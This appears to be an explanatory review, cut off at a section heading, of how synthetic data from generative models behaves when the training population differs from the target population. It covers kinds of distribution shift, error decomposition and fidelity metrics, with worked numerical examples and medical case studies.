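# Generative models and synthetic data when the training population differs from the deployment population

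## Generative models, synthetic data and the kinds of population difference

A generative model learns the patterns in a collection of data and can produce new examples that follow them. These examples, called synthetic data, may be patient records, survey answers or images that resemble real ones but belong to no real person. Hospitals and statistical offices release synthetic data mostly because privacy rules keep them from sharing real data, and researchers also use synthetic data to enlarge small datasets. A trained generative model, or generator, reproduces the patterns of its source population, the people whose data trained it. The target population, the people to whom someone later applies the model or its output, is often a different group.

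South Korea's National Cancer Data Center, for example, distributes synthetic colorectal cancer records from a generator trained on patients at three leading cancer hospitals. In *Evaluation of the Applicability of Synthetic Data*, Jang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared 30,683 of these records with 2,170 real surgical patients at a fourth hospital, in Hwasun.

| | Synthetic records | Fourth hospital |
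|---|---|---|
| Died within seven years | 6.3% | 19.9% |
| Perineural invasion (tumour growing along nerves) | 0.7% | 29.4% |
| Adenocarcinoma, the usual tumour type | 55.6% | 97.2% |
| Stage IV (the most advanced) | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| No chemotherapy after surgery | 74.8% | 27.1% |
| Median age | 63 | 67 |

They then trained survival models on the synthetic records in twelve configurations and applied them to the fourth hospital's patients without adaptation. In ten configurations, the model ranked patients worse than one trained on the hospital's own records, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The gains in the other two were too small to distinguish from chance. The worse rankings may have arisen because the patients themselves differed, because the hospitals recorded the same things differently, or because the generator reproduced its source data poorly, and each of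 these problems needs a different remedy.

### What a generator learns, and three ways to use it

A generator learns a joint distribution, which is how often each combination of values occurs. In the Korean synthetic records, 40% of patients are women and 23% have stage III disease. Beyond these two separate frequencies, the joint distribution also covers how many patients are 63-year-old women with stage III tumours who had chemotherapy and were alive seven years later. No dataset has enough patients to fill every such combination, so the generator has to smooth between the combinations that appear in its data.

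Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, write P for the training population and Q for the distribution from which the user samples. In the simplest case, Q is the generator's best approximation to P, so Q will match the target population only if the training population was already similar to it or someone makes an adjustment.

The most familiar use of a generator is to sample whole records, as the Korean data center did. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. Their model, Delphi-2M, was trained on the diagnoses of about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, and can sample a complete medical history from birth to death.

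A user can also ask for records with chosen attributes. Someone building a classifier for a rare drug reaction might request only records of patients who had the reaction, so that the classifier has more cases to learn from.

The user can also supply a real person's record and let the model continue it. A model that does this event by event is a generative event model. Shmatko and colleagues used Delphi-2M to continue the records of about 63,600 people from age 60, based on what the records held at that age. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 futures for each intensive-care patient and used the share containing an event as that event's predicted risk.

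These uses carry over different amounts of the source population. Generating whole records carries over both the mix of patients and the relationships between their characteristics. When the user chooses some attributes, they control how often those attributes occur, but the source still determines the rest of each record. A continued record starts from a real patient in the target population, so the starting mix is right, but the continuation reflects how sick such patients usually became at the source hospitals and how doctors there usually treated them.

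### Four kinds of difference

Let X stand for the inputs (age, blood pressure, a scan) and Y for the outcome to predict.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), differs between the populations, but the probability of the outcome given the inputs, P(Y|X), does not. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and applied to an older population.

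Under label shift, the outcome's frequency, P(Y), differs between the two populations, but the distribution of inputs given the outcome, P(X|Y), does not. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on data in which a disease is rare and then used during an outbreak. Sick patients look the same as before, but there are many more of them.

Under concept shift, P(Y|X) differs between the training and deployment populations. For example, after a hospital adopts a better treatment protocol, its patients survive more often than earlier patients who looked the same on admission.

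Measurement shift occurs when the same facts are recorded, coded or tested for differently in the two populations. For example, a model may be trained on body mass index measured in a clinic and then applied to patients' self-reported figures.

A difference in prevalence, the share of people with a condition, is not enough to identify which of these kinds of difference is present. Suppose the risk of some disease is 5% for 60-year-olds and 20% for 80-year-olds in both populations. A source population split evenly between the two ages has a prevalence of 12.5%, while a target population with four 80-year-olds for every 60-year-old has a prevalence of 17%. Only the age mix differs, so this is pure covariate shift, and a model that had learned the two risks correctly would need no correction.

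Misidentifying the kind of population difference wastes effort. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs differ and try reweighting, which means counting some records more than others so that their mix matches the target. It barely helps, because the two hospitals' monitoring equipment gives different readings for the same patient. The remedy was to calibrate the measurements. Their real example is the redefinition of sepsis, based first on inflammation and later on organ dysfunction, which altered who counted as septic without any change in the patients. To an analyst with only the old and new datasets, that would look much like concept shift.

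Butler and colleagues judge combinations of these shifts to be "more common than not" in healthcare. The Korean table fits that judgement, since age, stage, treatment and outcome all shifted together.

### Selection and overlap

Populations can differ because conditions differ between places. Very often, though, a dataset differs from the population it was drawn from because of who was included.

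One way training and deployment populations can differ is that the training data come from volunteers. A generator trained on UK Biobank learns the health of people who volunteer for research, who are healthier than the general population on several measures. According to *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, 4.4% of participants reported poor health, compared with 9.3% of the eligible census population, even though participants were about three and a half years older on average. In *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*, 15% of male participants aged 45 to 54 smoked, compared with 22% of men that age nationally. *Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population* puts overall cancer incidence 10% lower in the cohort, and lung cancer incidence more than 30%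 lower.

The model also learns from survivors, because the cohort recruited living people, mostly between 40 and 70. Its data therefore contain no deaths before recruitment. Shmatko and colleagues point out that this distorts mortality directly, and also the incidence of deadly diseases such as cancer, because people who died early of them never enrolled.

A training population can also differ because it includes only patients who were tested. Doctors biopsy a skin lesion only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset of biopsy-confirmed diagnoses leaves out most ordinary moles (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019, *Causality matters in medical imaging*). This problem is known as selective labels. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) treats it together with covariate shift, because a hospital importing a model usually faces both.

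Castro and colleagues classify selection by what determines entry into the dataset. If entry depends only on the inputs, as in a study open to anyone over 50, the distribution of outcomes given those inputs doesn't change, and the effect resembles covariate shift. If entry depends only on the outcome, the effect resembles label shift. Entry that depends on both is worse because it creates associations that are absent from the wider population. For example, suppose a clinic sees only people with diabetes or hip pain, two conditions that are unrelated in the surrounding town. Every patient without hip pain has diabetes, so hip pain appears to protect against diabetes in the clinic's records. A generator that fits these records well will reproduce the false association.

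Repairing these problems usually requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the target population also occurs in the source data. Ulichney and Coston formalize this by requiring the target density divided by the source density, p_T(x)/p_S(x), to stay below some finite constant for every set of inputs x. If some x occurs in the target but never in the source, the denominator is zero and no such constant exists. With selective labels, every kind of patient in the source must also have had some chance of getting the test. Ulichney and Coston also assume that outcomes given inputs are the same in both populations, and that testing depended only on recorded characteristics. Neither assumption can be checked directly from the data.

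A lack of overlap is easy to miss with a generator, because it will usually produce output even where the training data has no coverage. Delphi-2M can extend a health history past age 80, but UK Biobank has little follow-up at those ages, and Shmatko and colleagues say the model is not reliable there. Thin overlap is also a problem. Only 209 of the Korean synthetic patients had perineural invasion. Matching the fourth hospital's share would require counting each of them about 43 times, along with any oddities in their records.

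### Fidelity, prevalence and prediction

A population difference can damage fidelity, prevalence or downstream prediction without damaging all three. Fidelity is how closely the distribution of generated data matches a specified real population. Prevalence is the share of people who have a condition, give a particular answer or experience an event. Downstream prediction refers to the performance of forecasts based on a generator's simulated futures, or of other models trained on its output.

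The population has to be named because the same data can closely match one population and differ greatly from another. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a set of artificial hospital records meant for testing software, closely follows the broad diagnosis mix of its source material but is documented as "not population-calibrated". General health-status codes, which cover reasons such as routine contact with health services, make up 9.3% of its diagnoses and 2.9% of its source's. In the output of Synthea, a patient simulator aimed at a general population, they make up 56.8%. Estimates of how often people visit a doctor for routine reasons would therefore differ greatly between Synthetic Hospital and Synthea, and comparing Synthetic Hospital only with its source would not reveal this.

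Synthetic data can have the right prevalence and still be useless for training a predictive model. If a generator reproduced the frequency of every diagnosis but scrambled which diagnoses occur together, its output would pass any check on prevalence, but a model trained on it would learn nothing useful. Data with the wrong prevalence can still be useful for prediction. When someone requests a dataset that is half cases and half healthy people, the prevalence is deliberately unrealistic, but a classifier can still learn what distinguishes the cases.

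### Ranking patients well and still getting the risks wrong

Prediction involves two abilities, ranking patients by risk and estimating their probabilities accurately. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the event above a random patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among patients given a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 should have the event.

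Suppose a model predicts the risk of sepsis for ten patients, two of whom go on to develop it. It gives those two risks of 90% and 70%, and the other eight 80%, 60%, 50%, 50%, 40%, 40%, 30% and 30%. There are sixteen ways to pair a patient who develops sepsis with one who does not, and the model orders all of them correctly except 70% against 80%. Its AUROC is therefore 15/16, or 0.94, which is excellent. But the ten risks add up to 5.4 expected cases, when there were only two. Dividing every risk by 2.7 brings the expected number to exactly two and leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the order stays the same. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example. If all the risks from an ovarian cancer model were divided by 100, its AUROC would stay the same, but even women at extremely high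 risk would be advised against advanced surgery.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example of the consequences, comparing two British scores for ten-year cardiovascular risk tested on two million patients. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and good calibration. NICE Framingham ranked people slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.776, but overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

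Label shift usually worsens calibration but leaves AUROC almost unchanged. AUROC compares a random case with a random non-case, so the relative numbers of cases and non-cases don't affect it if each group looks the same in both populations. Calibration depends heavily on those numbers. In medical image classification, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) reports that calibration error generally grows as prevalence at deployment moves away from prevalence during development. A model developed at a hospital with a high proportion of severe cases will tend to overstate risk at one with a lower proportion. Covariate shift can instead lower AUROC while calibration holds. For example, if all patients are about 80, age no longer helps to tell them apart, even if each predicted risk is correct.

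A good AUROC in a new hospital is weak evidence that the predicted risks are usable there, but it is often the only evidence available. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, notes that evaluations of machine-learning models omit calibration more often than any other measure.

### Generator error

Synthetic data can be wrong even when the source and target populations are the same. A hospital that uses synthetic records of its own patients still has generator error, which is the gap between the generated data and the source population. Population difference is the gap between the source and target populations, and it would remain even if the generator were perfect.

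Generator error can come from too little training data, a model too simple for the patterns in the data, or the smoothing away of rare values. Some error is deliberate, because formal privacy guarantees require random perturbation, which moves the generated distribution away from the real one, as Abdel-Azim and colleagues explain. In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) consider a data holder who gives synthetic records to an outside analyst, who wants the results they would have got from the real records. With common generators, neither party generally knows which properties of the real data survived, so the analyst cannot tell a reliable finding from an artefact.

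Results from Delphi-2M give a rough measure of each gap separately. A second version of the model, trained only on synthetic records and tested on real UK Biobank participants, had an average AUROC of 0.74, against 0.76 for the original. The source and target populations were the same, so the loss is generator error. The original model, applied unchanged to Danish registry data, scored 0.67, against 0.69 in a comparable British test. That test involved no synthetic records, so the loss comes from the change of population. This change includes a difference in measurement, because the Danish data had no information on smoking, alcohol or body mass. Both losses are small, but AUROC measures only ranking.

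The two gaps can also cancel. If 10% of source patients die, a faulty generator produces data in which 15% die, and the target hospital's death rate is also 15%, the synthetic data will, by coincidence, look perfectly suited to that hospital.

In the Korean case, the gaps are hard to separate because Jang and colleagues compared the synthetic records only with the fourth hospital, never with the real patients of the three source hospitals. Sicker patients in Hwasun could explain part of the difference in deaths. Coding could explain part of the difference in tumour type, because the synthetic records list mucinous carcinoma separately from adenocarcinoma, while pathologists usually class it as a subtype. The researchers also dropped records with missing values on both sides, and this selection may have contributed. The synthetic death rate, however, points to the generator or to this filtering.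 In the synthetic data, 8.4% of patients have stage IV cancer but only 6.3% of all patients die within seven years, which is hard to believe of any real hospital because most people with stage IV colorectal cancer do not live that long.

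## Where the error in generated data comes from

Generator error and population difference sometimes add up and sometimes cancel, and a few formulas bound both effects. P_S denotes the distribution of the source population, P_T that of the target population, and Q that of the generator's output.

An invented example keeps the arithmetic simple. In the source population, 80% of people are young and 20% are old, and a disease affects 5% of the young and 20% of the old. Its prevalence is therefore 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. Compare two possible target populations, each of them half old:

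| | Source | Older target | Older, sicker target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are old | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Disease rate among the young | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Disease rate among the old | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Prevalence | 8% | 12.5% | 17.5% |

The older target differs from the source only by covariate shift. The older, sicker target also has concept shift, because old people there have the disease more often than old people in the source.

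### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no cases in common. The source and the older target differ most on the event "this person is old", which has a probability of 20% in the source and 50% in the target, so the distance is 0.30.

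For any single event, the gap between the generator and the target cannot exceed the gap between the generator and the source plus the gap between the source and the target. The same therefore holds for the largest gaps, which gives the triangle inequality:

TV(Q, P_T) ≤ TV(Q, P_S) + TV(P_S, P_T)

The first term on the right is generator error and the second is population difference. Q does not appear in the second term, so more source data or a better model can shrink only the first.

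The sum is an upper limit because the two errors can partly cancel. The triangle inequality also gives a lower limit, TV(P_S, P_T) − TV(Q, P_S). If a generator is within 0.02 of the source and the source is 0.30 from the target, the synthetic data must be between 0.28 and 0.32 from the target. Cancellation can bring the synthetic data closer to the target than the source is, but by no more than the generator's own error, which is small if the generator is good.

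Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, use this distance to bound the error in averages. If a quantity such as a model's loss always lies between 0 and M, its averages in two populations differ by at most M times the distance. For prevalence, M is 1, so a distance of 0.30 rules out an error above 30 percentage points. This bound is loose, since the actual gaps in the example are 4.5 and 9.5 points. The distance is also 0.30 for both targets. Raising the disease rate among old people moves some of them from healthy to sick, but the populations still differ most in the share of people who are old. The distance is also hard to measure in practice. Kua and Song could not compute it for images and estimated only a lower bound.

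The choice of model can greatly change the first term. Kua and Song trained four generators on the same small photographs, with the same number of training updates, and scored them by Fréchet inception distance, a common measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones (lower is better). The worst generator scored 113.9 and the other three scored 11.0 or less. These scores show how much generators trained on the same data can differ, but they do not estimate total variation.

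Sampling more records from a finished generator reduces the error much less. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) separates the error of an estimate into parts and finds that a larger synthetic sample removes only the sampling noise. The error then levels off at a minimum determined by the fitted generator. In the invented example, ten million records from a perfect generator would give a very precise prevalence estimate of 8.0%, still 9.5 points too low for the older, sicker target population.

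*LLMs on the Line* (2025) provides related evidence from language models. It used more than 6,000 model checkpoints to study how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another. The training data had the largest effect on that relationship, while model size, context length and optimizer settings had little or none. A larger model may have lower loss on both datasets, but lowering the loss on the second for a given loss on the first mostly requires different training data.

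### Cross-entropy and the cost of missing cases

Total variation never exceeds 1, so it says little about how badly a generator handles cases it almost never produces. Cross-entropy is more informative there. It is the average of −log Q(x) over the cases x that occur in the target:

H(P_T, Q) = −Σ P_T(x) log Q(x)

A case that is likely under Q adds little to the average, and a case that is nearly impossible under Q adds a lot. Replacing log Q(x) with log P_T(x) − log [P_T(x)/Q(x)] splits the sum into two parts:

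H(P_T, Q) = H(P_T) + KL(P_T || Q)

The entropy of the target, H(P_T), measures how varied its cases are and remains even if Q is perfect. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P_T || Q), is the average of log [P_T(x)/Q(x)] over target cases. It is a penalty for using the wrong distribution, equal to zero if Q equals P_T and positive otherwise.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the target and a share Q of the generator's output. Its contribution to the penalty, in bits, is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/Q). This is zero when Q is also 10%. Each tenfold cut in Q adds another 0.33 bits, so the contribution is 0.33 bits at a share of 1%, 0.66 bits at 0.1% and 1.66 bits at one in a million. The contribution has no upper limit, and the penalty is infinite when Q is zero.

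Training gives little protection against this. Developers fit many generators, including language models, by minimizing cross-entropy on the source data, where each case counts in proportion to its frequency. Suppose the same group makes up 0.1% of the source. A generator that cuts its share to one in a million raises the cross-entropy on source data by about 0.01 bits. On target data, where the group is a hundred times as common, the increase is about 1 bit relative to a perfect copy of the source. If the group never occurs in the source, leaving it out does not raise the cross-entropy in training at all.

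Some types of generator are likely to give some real records zero probability. Variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks build each record from a short list of random numbers. According to Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, these generators' output will therefore most likely have fewer dimensions than the real data, like a sheet of paper in a room. The generator has zero probability of producing real records off the sheet.

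Cross-entropy can be higher in a new population because that population is more varied, even if the generator fits it no worse. In the example, a generator that matches the source population perfectly has a cross-entropy of 1.10 bits per person there and 1.93 bits in the older, sicker target population. Of the 0.83-bit rise, 0.49 bits come from the target's greater variety and 0.34 from the mismatch between the generator and the target. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) has the same problem with word frequencies. Entropy varied by 1.86 bits across its eleven test sets, so it compares training corpora only within a test set.

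The penalty is also a poor guide to which difference matters for a given use. Of the 0.34 bits, 0.32 come from the age mix and only 0.02 from the higher disease rate among old people, yet that higher rate raises the target's prevalence from 12.5% to 17.5%.

### Splitting the error in a mean

Someone who estimates a prevalence from synthetic data needs to know how much of the error comes from the mix of people and how much from their outcomes. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) derives this split for companies that survey simulated customers, adapting a method for prediction models from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023).

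Let p_S(x) and p_T(x) be the shares of the source and target populations with inputs x, and let μ_S(x) and μ_T(x) be the average outcomes of those people. In the example, x is the age group and μ is its disease rate. The gap between the two means is

Σ p_T(x) μ_T(x) − Σ p_S(x) μ_S(x)

Now add and subtract Σ p_S(x) μ_T(x), the mean for a population with the source's mix and the target's outcomes. The total stays the same, but it now separates into two terms:

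- **Covariate term:** Σ [p_T(x) − p_S(x)] μ_T(x)
- **Concept term:** Σ p_S(x) [μ_T(x) − μ_S(x)]

For the older, sicker target, the share of old people rises by 0.3 and the share of young people falls by 0.3. The covariate term is therefore 0.3 × 30 − 0.3 × 5 = 7.5 points. Only the disease rate among old people changes, by 10 points, and old people make up 20% of the source, so the concept term is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. The two terms add up to the full gap of 9.5 points.

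Tigre and Souto applied their decomposition to the American National Election Studies, a survey in which people rate the political parties from 0 to 100. They compared these ratings with those a language model gave when prompted with matching demographics. For the Democratic Party, the averages were 5.9 points apart, with a concept term of 6.1 and a covariate term of just −0.2 because the demographics were matched. When they restricted the target to young Democrats, the gap grew to 33.1 points, with a covariate term of 11.5 and a concept term of 21.6. Their "source" is the language model's output, so it corresponds to Q rather than P_S, and their concept term includes generator error as well as any real difference between populations.

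### The order changes the answer

The intermediate population in that calculation had the source's mix and the target's outcomes. Using the target's mix and the source's outcomes is equally valid. The covariate term is then Σ [p_T(x) − p_S(x)] μ_S(x), or 0.3 × 20 − 0.3 × 5 = 4.5 points, and the concept term is Σ p_T(x) [μ_T(x) − μ_S(x)], or 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. The total gap is still 9.5 points, but the covariate term is 4.5 instead of 7.5 and the concept term is 5 instead of 2.

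The 3 points that moved come from both differences acting together. The target has 30 more old people per hundred, each with 10 points of extra risk, and 0.30 × 10 = 3. Whether these points count as covariate shift or concept shift depends on the order.

Only the 4.5 + 5 split gives the amount that reweighting recovers, whichever method produces the weights. Reweighting a perfect generator's records by age makes them half old, but the old records still describe people with a 20% disease rate. The overall rate becomes 12.5%, which is 4.5 points higher than before but still 5 points too low. An analyst who assumed that reweighting recovers the whole 7.5-point covariate term would expect 15.5%. Tigre and Souto describe the covariate term as potentially fixable by reweighting, but their formula uses the target's outcomes, so it can give the wrong amount when there is also concept shift.

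This order also lets an analyst calculate the 4.5-point covariate term before collecting any outcomes in the target population, because the term needs only the source's disease rates and the target's age mix, which a census may supply. Calculating the 5 points requires outcomes from the target. Tigre and Souto cite one rough substitute, a comparison of 680 replication studies in which a standardized measure of concept shift was, with high probability, no larger than the matching measure of covariate shift. That pattern may not hold for a hospital or a consumer panel.

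Real generators add their own error, and reweighting can enlarge it. Suppose old people are scarce in the source data and smoothing lowers their disease rate in the synthetic records from 20% to 18%. Before reweighting, this lowers the overall prevalence by 0.4 points, from 8% to 7.6%. After reweighting so that old people make up half the population, it lowers the prevalence by a full point, from 12.5% to 11.5%. The error grows because reweighting gives the old group 2.5 times its original weight.

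### DISDE and the shared distribution

Both orders fail where the populations do not overlap. If the target includes people over 90 and the source has none, the source provides no disease rate for them, so the 4.5 + 5 calculation is impossible. The other order fails in the same way when the source includes people the target lacks.

Cai and colleagues' method, called DISDE (for distribution shift decomposition), compares outcomes only where both populations have data. They designed it for a prediction model that performs worse in a new population, so the quantity they average is the model's loss, but the steps work equally well for a disease rate. DISDE introduces a shared distribution of inputs, s(x), proportional to

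p_S(x) p_T(x) / [p_S(x) + p_T(x)]

This is large where both populations have many people and zero where either has none. DISDE then goes from source to target in three steps:

1. Change the mix from the source's to the shared one, keeping the source's outcomes.
2. Change the outcomes from the source's to the target's, keeping the shared mix.
3. Change the mix from the shared one to the target's, keeping the target's outcomes.

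In the example, the shared distribution is 68.3% young and 31.7% old. The first step raises the prevalence from 8% to 9.76%, the second to 12.93% and the third to 17.5%. The second step is the concept term, and the first and third together make up the covariate term.

| Method | Covariate term | Concept term |
|---|---|---|
| Source mix, target outcomes as the midpoint | 7.5 | 2 |
| Target mix, source outcomes as the midpoint | 4.5 | 5 |
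| DISDE | 1.76 + 4.57 = 6.33 | 3.17 |

DISDE treats the two populations symmetrically, which neither order does, and people over 90 would enter only in the third step. The split still depends on the choice of shared distribution, and Cai and colleagues list alternatives. One, proportional to the smaller of p_S(x) and p_T(x), would make the concept term 2.86. Another, proportional to their sum wherever the two are similar enough, would make it 3.5. Cai and colleagues report that their qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to this choice. If the populations have no cases in common, no shared distribution exists and the method does not apply.

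To estimate the shared distribution, an analyst pools records from both populations and trains a classifier to predict each record's population from its inputs. If the pool has equal numbers from each, a source record's weight is the estimated probability that it came from the target. This weight cannot exceed 1, whereas the weight for matching the target fully, p_T(x)/p_S(x), has no upper limit, so limited overlap between the populations harms DISDE less than full reweighting.

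Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on models that use US census data to predict whether a person has a job. They trained one on data from West Virginia, without information on education, and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the drop to concept shift and 2.1 to covariate shift. When they added education to the inputs and retrained the model on the West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%.

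Concept shift may just be covariate shift in a variable missing from the data. Suppose that in both invented populations the disease affects 40% of old smokers and 10% of old non-smokers, but a third of old people smoke in the source and two-thirds do in the target. The disease rate among old people is then 20% in the source and 30% in the target. Reweighting by age and smoking recovers all 9.5 points, while reweighting by age alone recovers 4.5.

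Two further tests trained a model on data with too many people aged 25 or under and then applied it to the general population. In one test, the training data included nobody older. DISDE attributed 17.2 points of the drop to the third step, and training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the other test, the training data included some older people, but too few. The third step was again the largest, at 5.2 points compared with 2.0 for the first step, but reweighting alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. A large third step therefore does not prove that an analyst needs new data. Cai and colleagues caution that the division between the first and third steps can be somewhat arbitrary.

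### What conditioning on attributes can repair

A user can set the mix of attributes during generation instead of reweighting the finished records. In the procedure Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe, the user first draws the attributes from a specified distribution and then generates the rest of each record to fit them. Generating equal numbers of young and old people gives the synthetic data the target's age mix. With a perfect generator, the prevalence is 12.5%, the same as after reweighting.

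Conditioning lets the generator produce many different old people, so the user does not have to count a few of them many times. But they will still have the source's disease rate of 20%, and if the user specifies age but not smoking, a third will be smokers, as in the source.

Conditioning on the outcome can do harm. A user who knows that the target's prevalence is 17.5% might request that share of sick people. In the source, half of the sick and 17% of the healthy are old, so the resulting data are 23% old, while the target is 50% old. The prevalence is right, but the disease rate is 38% among the old and 11% among the young, when the true rates are 30% and 5%. A model trained on these records would overestimate the risk for young people by more than a factor of two. This request suits label shift, but here the age mix of the sick differs between the populations, with 86% old in the target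 and 50% in the source.

A request can also go beyond the source data. A study might include old people and people who take a new drug, but no old people who take it. Many generators will produce such patients anyway by combining the patterns they have learned. Suppose 5% of young people have a disease without the drug and 10% with it, and 20% of old people have it without the drug. If the drug adds five percentage points of risk at any age, 25% of old people who take it will have the disease. If it doubles the risk, 40% will. Both rules fit the source data equally well, so the rate in the synthetic records depends on how the generator combines the two effects. When a generator produces no records in some region, the synthetic data do not constrain how a classifier behaves there, as Odunlami and colleagues prove.

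## Fidelity to the source and to the target population

A fidelity score depends on the reference sample, the real records with which the generated ones are compared. A perfect copy of the invented source population would match new source records, but its total variation distance from either of the older target populations would be 0.30.

Most published scores use held-out source data, meaning records from the source population that the developers kept out of training. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (Akagi, Seki and colleagues, 2026) trained a patient simulator on the University of Tokyo Hospital's records up to 2022 and scored it on patients admitted to the same hospital in 2023. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) trained the CoMET models, also known as Curiosity, on records pooled from 310 health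 systems. It split the data by patient rather than holding out whole health systems, so the test patients came from the same pool as the training patients. Tests like these detect generator error, including memorization of the training records. They cannot detect a difference between the source and target populations, because the test records also come from the source population.

### Single variables

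The simplest measures compare one variable at a time. For a numeric variable, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the share of real values and the share of generated values below the threshold. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if their ranges don't overlap.

Across 85 common laboratory tests, Akagi and colleagues report a median statistic of 0.018 for the simulated week after each prediction. The median was 0.040 when they instead drew values from the hospital's 2022 data, ignoring the patient's history. The simulator beat that baseline, but the population it reproduced had hardly changed, since for a typical test the 2023 patients' results were within about four percentage points of the previous year's at every threshold.

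Comparing one variable at a time can reveal a change in the age mix or in the frequency of an outcome, but it can miss concept shift completely. Suppose the source and target populations are both 80% young and 20% old. A disease affects 5% of the young and 20% of the old in the source, but 7.5% of the young and 10% of the old in the target. The overall prevalence is 8% in both populations, so both variables match, although the risk for old people is half as high in the target.

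### Pairs of events and RMSLE

Medical records contain thousands of different codes, so researchers often summarize the errors in all their frequencies with one number. Waxler and colleagues use the root mean squared logarithmic error, or RMSLE. Let xᵢ be the real rate of event i, x̂ᵢ its rate in the generated records, N the number of events, and ε a small constant that prevents the logarithm of zero:

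RMSLE = √( (1/N) Σ [log₁₀(xᵢ + ε) − log₁₀(x̂ᵢ + ε)]² )

Their printed formula omits the division by N, but they describe the measure as a root-mean-square error on a logarithmic scale, which includes it. Because of the logarithms, only ratios matter. Generating a condition at 0.2% instead of 0.1% counts as much as generating one at 20% instead of 10%, and either error gives an RMSLE of 0.30 when computed for that condition alone. The measure ignores the direction of errors, so a model that doubles every rate scores the same as one that doubles half of them and halves the rest.

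Waxler and colleagues gave CoMET the histories of 20,000 held-out patients, simulated the next year 25 times for each, and compared the simulated years with the real ones. The largest model's RMSLE was 0.281 for diagnoses and 0.215 for medications, or typical errors by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6. Some of this error is due to chance, because many codes are rare. The comparison leaves out many of the sickest people. It included only patients who had a medical encounter more than a year after the simulation began, which excluded everyone who died during that year, and it dropped simulated years that had too many events to fit within 2,000 tokens.

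The same formula works for pairs of events, with xᵢ as the share of patients whose year contains both. This co-occurrence error would reveal the hidden concept shift above, because the share of people who are both old and sick falls from 4% to 2%. For the largest CoMET model, it ranged from 0.047 for pairs of medications to 0.210 for a laboratory test with a procedure. The single-event errors are higher, but the two aren't comparable, because a pair that never occurs in either set counts as a perfect match and there are a great many such pairs. The co-occurrence error can also miss relationships among three or more variables, such as a drug that is dangerous only for old people with kidney disease.

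### Classifiers, density and coverage

A classifier can compare all the variables at once. The analyst pools equal numbers of real and generated records, trains a model to tell them apart, and scores it on records it has not seen. An accuracy of 50% means it found no difference. The best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the real and generated distributions. The best classifier would therefore distinguish a perfect copy of the invented source population from either older target with 65% accuracy. The accuracy would be the same for both targets, even though one also has concept shift. A weak classifier, or one that does not include the outcome among its inputs, will miss more differences.

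A single overall distance between real and generated data can't distinguish a generator that makes excellent records of common patients from one that covers the whole population, as Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with two metrics, density and coverage. Both use a ball around each real record that reaches as far as its k-th nearest real neighbour. Density is the number of balls that contain a generated record, averaged over all generated records and divided by k. Coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one generated record.

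Neither density nor coverage measures the mix of patients well. Suppose the generated records perfectly copy a source that is 20% old, and we compare them with a target that is 50% old. The balls around young people contain 1.6 times as many generated records as they would if the age mix matched, and the balls around old people contain 0.4 times as many. These average to exactly 1, a perfect density. Coverage does fall, from 0.97 to 0.90 with k = 5 and samples of equal size. But more records are easy to generate, and with ten times as many, coverage rises above 0.99. Density and coverage are much better at finding patients whom the generator never produces, or records unlike any real patient.

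Bi and colleagues recommend calculating such measures for each subgroup, because an overall score can hide the loss of a small subgroup. The usefulness of these subgroup scores depends on choosing the right subgroups, since a generator can cover every natural cluster in the data and still misrepresent a group that doctors define by other criteria.

### Held-out likelihood

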